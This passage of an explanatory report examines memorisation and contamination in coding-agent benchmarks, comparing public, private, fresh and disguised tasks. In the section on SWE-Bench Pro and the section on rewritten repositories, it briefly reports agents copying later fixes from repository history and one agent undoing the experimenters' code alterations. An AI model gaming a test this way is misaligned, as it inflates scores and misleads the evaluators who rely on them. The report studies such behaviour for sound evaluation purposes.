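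In the other test, models had to reproduce whole functions that had been removed from a file. In Claude Opus 4's answers, 35% of the five-token sequences matched the repaired code for Verified tasks, compared with 18% for newer issues from the same projects. But its answers were only a few percentage points closer to the repaired functions than to the faulty ones. Most of what it remembered was therefore probably the function itself, which had been public long before the fix.

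### Screens that found little copying

Researchers can also look for memorised code in an agent's ordinary work. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark built on 18 open-source projects. Experts wrote new problem statements, but the refactoring tasks, which ask an agent to reorganise code without changing what it does, come from real changes that anyone can read online. For each passing patch, the researchers divided the number of added lines it shared with the reference solution by the number of distinct added lines across both patches, so a recited solution would score close to 1.

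Passing refactoring patches had an average overlap score of 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. Two patches that each add 30 lines and share 20 of them have 40 distinct lines between them, so they score 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, even though two thirds of each patch is the same. But refactoring consists largely of moving existing lines, so independent solutions will overlap a lot too. On test-writing tasks, which leave more freedom, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.08 and 0.11.

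Raghavendra and colleagues found no clear evidence of memorisation, but they note that this does not prove its absence. A few copied patches might not show up in an average, and an agent might reproduce the idea of a solution in different code. The result also doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit. The projects in SWE Atlas have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, and Raghavendra and colleagues think this makes developers of commercial models less likely to train on them. OpenAI's probe also found less recall on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference fix.

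Agents with web access could also have copied fixes they found online, but in SWE Atlas they searched GitHub's raw files in only 4 of 210 trials, and those four failed. Epoch AI prevents such copying in its runs of SWE-bench Verified by cutting off network access and deleting the repository's history after the issue.

Some developers now screen their own benchmark results for memorised answers. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, Anthropic looked for signs of memorisation in three versions of SWE-bench when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged tasks from its headline scores. *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a screen in which a Claude model compares each patch with the reference fix and estimates the probability that the patch came from memory. Identical code and distinctive comments raise the estimate,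 but overlap that any competent programmer would produce does not. The screen could still miss a remembered fix that has been reworded.

### Memory and unfair tests

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One was the Django task with the unmentioned `edit_only` parameter. GPT-5.2 had learned the name from Django's release notes, so it had memorized some of the project's later history, but not necessarily anything about the benchmark.

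Tasks like this are common among the ones that models fail. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. These roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out.

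Suppose an agent can write a correct repair for 80% of the 500 tasks, but the tests for 82 of them reject any repair that doesn't use a particular name. The agent scores about 67% if it remembers none of the names and about 73% if it remembers half. Exposure raises the score by more than six points, but also brings it closer to the 80% of bugs that the agent can fix. On a task with fair tests, memory instead makes the agent look better than it is.

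Very high scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. A companion page on SWE-bench from the same online summary reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. An agent that solved all 418 or so other tasks and none of the flawed ones would score only 84%, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 of the flawed tasks. It may have remembered what the tests required. It may also have guessed well, since a name like `get_annotation` is a natural choice, and some of the tasks may be easier to pass than the engineers thought.

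Recall experiments show that a model was exposed to a task, but not how much the exposure raised its score, since the model may recite a fix it could easily have worked out. Comparing scores on leaked tasks and other tasks doesn't isolate the effect of exposure either. Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues found that a StarCoder model's pass rate on APPS, a set of programming problems, was 4.9 times as high on leaked problems as on the rest, but the problems people copy online may also be easier.

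Spiesberger and colleagues trained small models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were rewordings of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They chose that rate as their estimate of how often such duplicates occur in real training data. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that they had not reworded. In a separate experiment with rewordings of half of the MBPP exercises, accuracy rose by 2 points on those exercises and by 7 points on the other half, while accuracy on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. These were short questions, not agent tasks, but if coding agents show the same effect, removing the tasks that a model can recite will leave much of the advantage from exposure in its score.

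## Scores on public, private and newly written tasks

Researchers can estimate how far an agent's score would fall without recall by also testing it on tasks it cannot have seen, either private or newly written. Evidence of recall does not by itself show the size of this drop. However, the public and unseen tasks may differ in more than novelty.

### A benchmark with a private set

In September 2025 the data company Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that allows such a comparison. It has 1,865 coding tasks in three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. A second set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories, which Scale AI withholds so that it can later check for overfitting to the public set. The private set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases that belonged to startups.

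The average reference fix changes 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in the older SWE-bench. One public task comes from Open Library, an online book catalog. Its import tool gets book details from Amazon, and the agent has to make it fall back on Google Books when Amazon has none. People rewrote the original discussion into a full description, added a list of requirements and, where needed, named the classes and functions that the tests use. Private tasks come with the same kind of information, so missing context should distort the comparison between public and private tasks less than it otherwise would.

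The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, as do those in SWE Atlas. One of the benchmark's authors called this "a best attempt at decontamination" on Hacker News, but said that only the private set offers true decontamination. If the licences work as intended, the public tasks are already less familiar to models than Django is, so comparing them with private tasks will understate the advantage of working in a very familiar project.

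Public tasks are better matched to held-out tasks than to private ones, because the public and held-out tasks both come from copyleft projects and went through the same editing. Only the public ones have been online as benchmark tasks, so higher scores on them than on the held-out ones would be good evidence that exposure to the benchmark raises scores. However, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's results page, says that the held-out results will not appear on the public leaderboards.

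### The launch scores and the turn limit

At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones. GPT-5's score fell further, from 23.1% to 14.9% (the paper reports 23.3% for the public tasks).

The gaps are much larger in the paper's second version. GPT-5, now set to high reasoning effort, solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. If these figures are taken at face value, Sonnet 4's pass rate is almost four fifths lower on private code.

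Most of that loss probably comes from the limit on turns. According to a note in the code repository for Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the original runs stopped at 50 turns or $2 per task, which held the models back. The note adds that the company was repeating the runs with 250 turns and no cost limit. (The first version of the paper mentions a limit of 200 turns, which doesn't match the note.) The second version of the paper reports the public scores under both sets of limits.

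| Model | Public, 50 turns and $2 | Public, 250 turns, no cost limit | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.7% |

Scale AI does not say whether it also repeated the private runs. It apparently did not, because models that appear in both versions of the paper have the same private scores in each, and five times as many turns would almost certainly have changed them. If the private runs used the old limits, their scores should be compared with the public scores obtained under the same limits. Sonnet 4's gap is then 8.5 points instead of 33.6, and GPT-5's is 10.2 instead of 26.1. The turn limit would account for about three quarters of Sonnet 4's apparent drop from public to private tasks and three fifths of GPT-5's.

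Even with equal limits, a lower private score can come from tasks needing more effort as well as from worse patches. With a limit of 50 turns, the Django run with the real names would have finished and the one with the disguised names would not. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failed public runs by cause. Sonnet 4's most common problem was running out of context, the amount of text a model can hold at once (35.6% of its failures). In another 17%, it kept reading files without making progress. If private code needs more searching, problems like these will be more common there, and higher limits might raise the private score more than the public one.

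### How certain the gap is

Four newer models allow a better comparison because Scale AI ran them on both sets with the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent. The public scores below come from Scale Labs. The private scores come from Scale's private leaderboard, as copied in September 2026 by Morph, a company that sells access to coding models.

| Model | Public | Private | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
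| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 ± 3.1 | 51.5 ± 5.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 ± 3.6 | 43.4 ± 6.0 | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 ± 3.6 | 44.7 ± 6.1 | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 ± 3.6 | 47.1 ± 6.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

The margins after the scores are 95% confidence intervals. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.55 and n = 731, this gives a margin of 3.6 points, the same as Scale Labs reports for Muse Spark. The private set is less than half the size of the public one, so its margins are wider.

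We get the margin for a gap by squaring the two scores' margins, adding them and taking the square root. For Muse Spark 1.1, √(3.1² + 5.5²) is about 6.3, so the gap is 10 ± 6.3 points, or roughly 4 to 16. Chance in which tasks were drawn is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. For Claude Opus 4.6, √(3.6² + 6.1²) is about 7.1, so the gap is 4.8 ± 7.1 points, or roughly −2 to 12. The model may therefore do equally well on the private tasks, or even slightly better.

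All four models did worse on the private set, by about 10 points on average. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate experiments, because the models all attempted the same tasks. If the 276 private tasks happen to be harder, every model will score lower on them.

The formula also treats each task as an independent draw, although the tasks come from only 29 codebases. Deng and colleagues found that pass rates varied greatly between the public repositories. In some, every model stayed below 10%, and in others certain models exceeded 50%. Suppose, as an invented figure, that an agent's pass rate has a standard deviation of 15 points across repositories. The standard error is then 15 ÷ √11, or 4.5 points, for the average over 11 repositories and 3.5 points for the average over 18. The choice of repositories alone gives the gap between the two averages a margin of error of about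 11 points. If the invented figure is anywhere near right, we can conclude from a 10-point gap that these 18 codebases were harder than these 11, but not much about private code in general.

Older leaderboard entries have much larger gaps between public and private scores, but these gaps are less reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the public tasks and 23.4% on the private ones. Opus 4.6 scored only 6 points higher on the public tasks but twice as high on the private ones. The new model may have improved mainly on unfamiliar code, but Scale AI also changed the scaffold between the two evaluations and may have changed the budget for private runs. Scale AI found the old and new scaffolds comparable for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the budget is the more likely reason.

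### What else differs between public and private code

The public and private sets may also differ in programming language. At launch, most models did better on the public tasks in Go and Python than on those in JavaScript and TypeScript, where scores ranged from almost 0% to over 30%. Deng and colleagues do not give the mix of languages in the private set, but startups often build web products, so it may well contain more JavaScript and TypeScript.

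Code quality may differ too. The public repositories are established projects with many users and thorough documentation. A startup's code may have fewer users and less documentation, which would make it harder for any newcomer to work with. Deng and colleagues explain the lower private scores by the greater complexity of company codebases, without attributing them to a lack of memorised answers.

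Grading agents on unwritten conventions can lower their scores by more than any of the gaps in the table. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives agents short, natural requests and computes two scores. The basic score depends on whether the code works. The stricter score counts only "tasteful" solutions, which must also follow the practices of the codebase, including some that the request never mentions. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks by the basic standard but only 15.9% by the stricter one. Claude Fable 5 fell from 46.5% to 29.1%. Both scores cover the same tasks, equally familiar to the agent, so the drops come entirely from the grading. SWE-Bench Pro relies on tests and detailed requirements, so conventions probably matter less there, but they could be important in other benchmarks built on company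 code.

Scaffolds can also create a false gap when a public score comes from the model's developer and a private one from someone else. Morph lists 56.4% for GPT-5.2 Codex with OpenAI's own scaffold and 41.0% with Scale's, both on public tasks. The model's private score, also from Scale, is 27.7%. Of the 28.7-point gap between 56.4% and 27.7%, 15.4 points come from the change of scaffold rather than from the private code. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* avoids this problem on the public set by running every model with the same scaffold.

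Some agents also found the answers on disk, because the public tasks came with each repository's full history, including the later fix. According to Morph, one user reported that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks under mini-swe-agent, and the company Datacurve reported the same behaviour by Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed. Scale AI has not said which of its scores this affected. If Opus 4.6 copied the answers to 12% of the public tasks and would otherwise have failed them, its public score without copying would be about 40%, below its private score. But the private tasks may have had the same fault, since private repositories also have histories. The Center for AI Safety removed the answers from its version of the public tasks.

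### The audit and the revised tasks

OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later examined SWE-Bench Pro in the same way and withdrew the recommendation. By then, the best public score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately and found 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests demanded details that the description did not mention, and some descriptions pointed agents towards the wrong behaviour. Other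 tests were too weak to reject incomplete fixes.

As with Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, the best score is too high to come from sound tasks alone. The agent scored 80.3%, passing about 587 tasks, but the benchmark has only 531 sound tasks even by OpenAI's lower count of broken ones. Weak tests, which the automated review found in 4.1% of the benchmark, could explain about 30 of the passes beyond those 531. That leaves at least 26 passes on tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made the agent fail.

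OpenAI did not audit the private set, and a different share of broken tasks there could produce a gap between public and private scores even if the private tasks were no more novel. Suppose an agent passes 80% of sound tasks and 20% of broken ones. If 30% of the public tasks and 45% of the private ones are broken, the agent scores 62% on the public set and 53% on the private one.

Grading errors can also make a real gap look smaller. Morph reports that Datacurve found the benchmark's tests rejecting 24% of correct solutions and accepting 8.5% of incorrect ones. If the public and private sets both had these error rates, a true gap of 15 points would appear as about 10, because the tests would fail some correct solutions to public tasks and pass some incorrect solutions to private ones.

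In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers, a list of hidden requirements and a second score on any cleaner subset. If leaderboards also scored only the sound tasks in the public and private sets, readers could see how much of the gap between public and private scores remains.

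Scale AI has since revised the public tasks. Version 2 appeared on 22 September 2026 with 642 tasks, according to Morph. That is 89 fewer than before, so Scale AI must have kept, and perhaps repaired, at least 111 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's automated review had judged broken. In October, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4%, Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, they scored 98%, 92.16% and 92.2%, respectively.

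At that level, Opus 5 fails only about four of the 642 tasks. Its knowledge cut-off is May 2026 and Fable 5.1's is June 2026, so the original tasks had been public for at least eight months before either model's training data ended. The revised version keeps agents offline, so they can't have looked up the fixes. The scores could come from skill, memory or both, and a benchmark that models almost never fail can't be used to tell which.

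A private score for the same three models would help, but none seems to exist. Scale's October list has no private leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro, and Morph's copy of the earlier private leaderboard doesn't include any of these models.

The nearest substitute is Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses code licensed from companies. The tasks involve work such as billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system, often across several services. Fable 5.1, using Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, solved 38.8% of them. With the same scaffold, it scored 99.1% on the revised public tasks, about 60 points higher.

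That gap is too large to be chance, although the 38.8% is very uncertain. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and each model attempted each one eight times. If Fable 5.1 solved some tasks every time and others never, the margin of error would be about 30 points. But nobody matched the two sets of tasks for difficulty, and Specific Labs deliberately chose tasks that require agents to understand each company's rules and coding conventions. Novelty, difficulty and unwritten conventions could all have contributed to the gap, and the scores don't show how much each one did.

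### Tasks newer than the model

Fresh tasks let researchers test models without private code and check whether a model's pass rate falls at its knowledge cut-off. LiveCodeBench, an early benchmark of this kind, collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared. When Jain, Han and colleagues introduced it in 2024, one of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards, around the time its training data ended. GPT-4o had a similar drop from November 2023, but several other models had no clear drop.

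A fall in scores at the training cut-off could also mean that the problems became harder at about that time. Comparing models with different cut-offs helps to check this. In an invented example, model A's training data ends in December and model B's ends the following summer. On tasks from the autumn, A scores 60% and B scores 62%. On tasks from the spring, A scores 48% and B scores 57%. Both sets of tasks predate model B's cut-off, but its score still fell by 5 points, so the spring tasks are probably harder. Model A's score fell by 12 points, and the extra 7 points are probably due to the tasks being new to it. This method assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same amount.

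LiveCodeBench uses short, self-contained problems. SWE-bench-Live also collects recent tasks, but for agents that work in repositories. Its first release, in 2025, had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, all based on issues opened since 2024. With the same scaffold and settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 19% of these tasks and 43% of those in SWE-bench Verified. However, this compares two different benchmarks, not tasks from before and after a training cut-off in the same benchmark. Software assembled the newer tasks without the human vetting that the Verified tasks had. The newer tasks also come from many more projects, so novelty probably explains only part of the 24-point gap.

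SWE-rebench, from the AI company Nebius, also collects tasks from GitHub automatically. It runs all models with one simple scaffold and flags scores on tasks older than a model's release, because the model may have seen those tasks. This makes it a useful source of comparison tasks for other experiments, including the one that disguised Django.

Detecting a change in pass rate at the training cut-off takes many tasks. At a pass rate of 50%, a batch of 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A researcher needs roughly 190 tasks on each side of the cut-off to distinguish a 10-point fall from no change. Software can now gather tens of thousands of tasks, but few of them are new to the latest models. Fable 5.1 was on sale by September, so only about three months of tasks were newer than its cut-off at release.

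A recently written task in a famous repository is also only partly new to a model, as the second report about Django's display method would be to a model that had seen only the first. An issue's date can be misleading too, because the bug may have been in the code for years and someone may have suggested the eventual fix in an older thread.

This prior knowledge probably helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the file-naming test by Prathifkumar and colleagues, where it named a correct file for 34% of the fresh issues from their text alone. It would have had no such knowledge of a company's own framework. A model whose score does not fall at its cut-off may therefore be able to solve new issues in Django, but it could still have trouble with an unfamiliar repository.

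### Tasks written from scratch

Benchmark makers can also write new tasks instead of waiting for them to appear on GitHub, as Datacurve did for DeepSWE, released in May 2026. No reference fix exists until the writers produce one, so a model cannot have learned it from the project's history. But later models may train on a task once the makers publish it.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 such tasks in 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. A practising engineer wrote each one as a change request for a specific version of the code. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Before release, Pigott checked that the reference solution got full marks and that the unchanged repository got none. Nearly half of the tasks also come with other patches that the grader has to judge correctly, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones.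 Pigott published 24 tasks and kept the other 76 private to limit contamination.

Seven models each attempted every task five times, using the same surrounding software. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, and the weakest three models scored between 32% and 34%. On 80 of the tasks, no model got full marks in all five runs.

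These codebases are open-source projects, so models may have seen much of the code in training, although the title calls them unfamiliar. The scores are low partly because Pigott selected tasks that were difficult for current frontier models. This kind of selection can lower scores drastically. If an agent solves 210 of 300 draft tasks and the makers keep the 90 it failed plus 10 it solved, it will score about 10% on the finished benchmark, compared with 70% on all the drafts.

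The same problem affects the comparison with Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), where Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3%, compared with 99.2% on the revised SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition grades solutions by whether a project's maintainers would accept them, and a solution that breaks a blocking rule gets zero. The tasks are also larger than those in version 1.1, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. From version 1.1 to 2.0, Gemini 4 Argon's score fell by 21 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 9. Gemini may have been more familiar than Claude with the older tasks, but larger tasks and stricter grading could also have lowered its score more.

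Fable 5.1 has a score on three of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Code | Tasks | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, version 2 | Public | Published, from past changes | 99.1% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Public | Newly written | 46.5% |
| Real-SWE | Private | From companies' own work | 38.8% |

Private code is probably not the main cause of Fable 5.1's 60-point gap, because most of the drop already appears on ExpertCrowd-SWE, where the code is public. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, so its scores are not quite comparable with Real-SWE's, and with only ten private tasks, the 8-point difference between the two could easily be chance. An agent can't have memorized the fix for a newly written task, but these tasks are also harder, so an agent that had never seen any of the benchmarks might have scored in the same order.

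## Experiments that disguise the code or change the environment

Fable 5.1's 60-point gap between the revised SWE-Bench Pro and Real-SWE could have several causes because the two benchmarks contain different tasks. An experiment can rule out many of them by giving an agent the same task twice, once in its usual form and once with something familiar removed. Both versions have the same bug, tests and missing context. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for altering existing tasks instead of building a new benchmark. When an agent fails on a new benchmark, the cause is hard to identify because the environment and the form of the tasks are also new.

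Using the same tasks in both versions also makes the result more precise. Suppose an agent solves 45% of one set of 500 tasks and 37% of a different set of 500. The 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the agent instead attempts the same 500 tasks in both versions, the gap depends only on the tasks it solves in one version but not the other. An agent that solves 60 tasks only in the original version and 20 only in the altered one also scores 8 points lower on the altered version, but the margin of error is about 3.4 points.

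The weakness of this design is that altering a task to remove familiarity may also make it harder for someone who has never seen either version.

This problem appeared in tests of reasoning before it appeared in tests of coding agents. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10, and models did worse. For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school-level word problems from the benchmark GSM8K and wrote 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models tested did worse on the variants, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of limited logical reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of those models and took into account that variants of the same problem are not independent.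 Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the significance in half of those cases. Some small open models still do worse on the variants. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored lower on GSM-Symbolic (78.4%) than on GSM8K, even after extra training on logical relationships. Neither 2026 paper tested frontier models.

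### Four ways to disguise a repository

Chen and colleagues built a tool called SchrodingerRepo that disguises SWE-bench Verified tasks at four levels. At level 1, a language model rewrites the text of the issue, a second model checks that no requirement is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.

Level 2 renames the project's own files, folders, classes and functions. The tool splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently. Django's `QuerySet`, a class that represents a collection of database records, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" can become "Ledger" in other names too. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same. A translator between the agent and the repository replaces the real names in everything the agent reads and restores them in every command the agent sends, so the renaming doesn't change the files on disk.

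Level 3 changes the order of functions and classes within a file, as far as their dependencies allow. At level 4, another agent rewrites the code around the bug in a different form without fixing the bug. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues applied levels 3 and 4 only to the files or passages that the reference fix changes. The rest of the project kept its familiar order and style, so the experiment may understate the effect of these two changes.

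For levels 3 and 4, the project's tests had to confirm that the bug was still there and that everything that had worked before still did. People also compared 100 random tasks at each level with the originals and judged that both versions described the same problem and gave equivalent information. The published scores are averages over three different disguises of each task.

With all four levels switched on, every model solved fewer tasks and took many more actions.

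| Model | Pass rate, original | Pass rate, disguised | Fall in points | Average actions, original | Average actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 51.0 | 92.4 |

Gemini's score fell the most, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage in the recall experiment. We would expect a larger fall on those tasks if familiarity raises scores, but Gemini may also differ from the other models in how well it handles strange names. Comparing those tasks with the others within a single model would be a better test.

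Renaming caused most of the drop in pass rates. On its own, it lowered the pass rate by 7.4 points for GPT-5.1, 6.4 for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.0 for DeepSeek, whose score fell no further when the other three levels were added. Reordering and rewriting the code each lowered pass rates by between 0.8 and 3.4 points. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's pass rate by 2 points. The models may still have memorised the issues, since a paraphrase may well be enough for a model to identify a bug from its training data.

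The same pattern appeared when agents answered questions about a repository instead of repairing it. Chen and colleagues used 144 questions about three projects from the SWE-QA benchmark. The full disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.4, but it took 43% more actions. Renaming again had the largest effect.

### Where the extra actions went

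On SWE-bench Verified, exploration made up 83.6% of DeepSeek's extra actions and 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's, and editing and testing made up the rest. Exploration here means moving around the repository, searching it, reading files and running small pieces of code to see what they do.

On the Django display bug, for example, the agent that saw the real names searched once for `get_.*_display`, which led it to two files, and identified the change to make after looking at both.

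In the disguised version, the folder `db/models/fields` appeared as `storage_engine/object_models/entries`, and `base.py` as `anchor.py`. The agent had to look through the folders and search the source code and tests for anything related to display. After it found the code that generates the method, it also read the configuration files and the code that registers fields before it submitted the same patch.

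The increase from 37 to 217 actions is much larger than the average increase, which ranged from 62% for GPT-5.1 to 116% for DeepSeek. Input tokens rose by a larger proportion than actions. Both DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini read about three and a half times as many tokens with the disguise as without it.

The limit of 250 actions may have stopped some of DeepSeek's longer runs, but it is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4-mini's drop, because that model averaged only 20 actions on the disguised tasks. GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions were mostly reading and searching, while DeepSeek more often ran code to see how the repository behaved. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents that explore more are better at recovering what the disguise removes. This is plausible but not established, because the comparison covers so few models and DeepSeek also solved far more tasks to begin with.

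### Whether the new names are simply worse

`LedgerSuite` is probably a worse name than `QuerySet`, even for someone who has never used Django, because the class is for database queries. Renaming may therefore remove useful information as well as familiarity, and only the drop in performance from lost familiarity should be expected on new code with sensible names.

A model may do worse after a program's names are changed even if it hasn't memorized the original, because names help convey what code does. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, cite earlier research in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster. In their own experiments, they kept each program's structure but replaced its names with placeholders such as `var0` or with names from an unrelated program. Models generally did worse as the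 names became less informative or misleading, and they often described what the misleading names suggested instead of what the code did. The effect was smaller when the model could work out the answer from nearby code. The larger models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may be less easily misled.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how removing names from code can also remove information about what the code does. GPT-4o recognised a Python class as a game of Minesweeper when the class had its original names. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Many human readers would probably have had the same difficulty.

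Le and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names in its code. They replaced those names with terms from unrelated fields, such as `adrenaline_fd`. The average accuracy of four models fell by about 2 points on a set of ordinary Python classes and by about 9 points on solutions to programming contest problems. The original names in the contest solutions were mostly one or two letters long, so replacing them removed little information. The longer names may have made the code more distracting, but another test suggests that memory was also involved.

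In that test, Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs with different correct outputs. On the contest problems, GPT-4o answered with the old output in 13 samples when the programs had their original names and in 2 when the names were misleading. For Llama 4 Maverick, the number fell from 9 to 3. Familiar names can thus prompt a model to recall an answer, even when it is wrong. Disguising a repository removes this prompt along with the helpful information in the names.

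### The check on fresh tasks

If the new names were simply worse, they should also hurt performance on tasks that the model could not have seen in training. To test this, Chen and colleagues also disguised 110 fresh tasks from SWE-rebench. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.4-mini solved by about 24%. The same proportional drop on the fresh tasks would be only four or five tasks. If ten of the 110 tasks (an invented figure) changed outcome by chance between two runs under the same conditions, the difference in tasks solved would have a standard deviation of about three. A result of no change would then be nearly three times as likely if the disguise did no harm as if it made the agent fail four or five more tasks. This is weak evidence for the explanation by familiarity.

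The 19 solved tasks may also have been unusually easy. An agent that solves only one task in six probably succeeds mainly on tasks where the issue points clearly to the fault, and the project's names matter less on those tasks. The check covers only one model.

The number of actions is more informative because it includes every run, not just the 19 successful ones. GPT-5.4-mini's actions rose by 8% on the fresh tasks, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If bad names alone had made the agent search more, we would expect similar increases on both. According to Chen and colleagues, the increase on fresh tasks was also larger in old, widely used projects, which the model is more likely to have seen in training.

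The difference may have another explanation. Before the disguise, the agent already took more actions on the fresh tasks, 15.8 compared with 11.3. It may have been searching widely because it had no good idea where the fault was, in which case disguising the names would have little effect. But that would suggest that the names in famous projects help agents in a way that names in other projects do not.

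The cleanest way to separate the two effects would be to rename private code in the same way and compare the losses. People who have never used Django could also attempt the original and disguised tasks. If the disguise slowed them only slightly, we could attribute most of the agents' extra work to lost familiarity.

### Rewrites that leave most names alone

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, tested what happens when code changes but its main names stay the same. They rewrote repositories using a random selection from 14 kinds of change that do not affect what a program does, such as swapping the two branches of a condition or inserting code that never runs. Only one of the 14 changed existing names, and it only replaced those of local variables with synonyms, so files, classes and functions kept their original names.

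An agent can fail a task it solved earlier, so a single failure on an altered version is weak evidence that the alteration caused it. For each of 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 altered versions. Even then, a change on a single task could be distinguished from chance only if it was at least about 25 points, so their conclusions rest on averages over tasks.

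Mahmud and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The pass rate fell by at most 6.7 points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of the combinations. The average fall was about 2 points, similar to the fall from reordering and rewriting in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Together, the two studies suggest that agents depend more on a project's names than on the exact form of its code. The comparison is rough, though, because the rewrites changed only around 7% of the lines in a typical task.

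Some of the changes also made the tasks harder for anyone. The tool could plant dead code containing words from the issue, so that a search for those words returned false leads. Such leads misled Claude Opus 4.5 in one run on Open Library. In another run, MiniMax M2.5 found the alterations in the repository's commit history and undid them before fixing the issue.

Costs rose even where the pass rate hardly changed. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4% to 23% more after the rewrites, depending on the model and scaffold. The number of steps did not always rise with the cost. With one scaffold, Opus 4.5 took about 20% fewer steps on the altered versions but wrote more than twice as much text per step, and its total cost rose by 4%. The step count alone would have made the altered tasks look easier.

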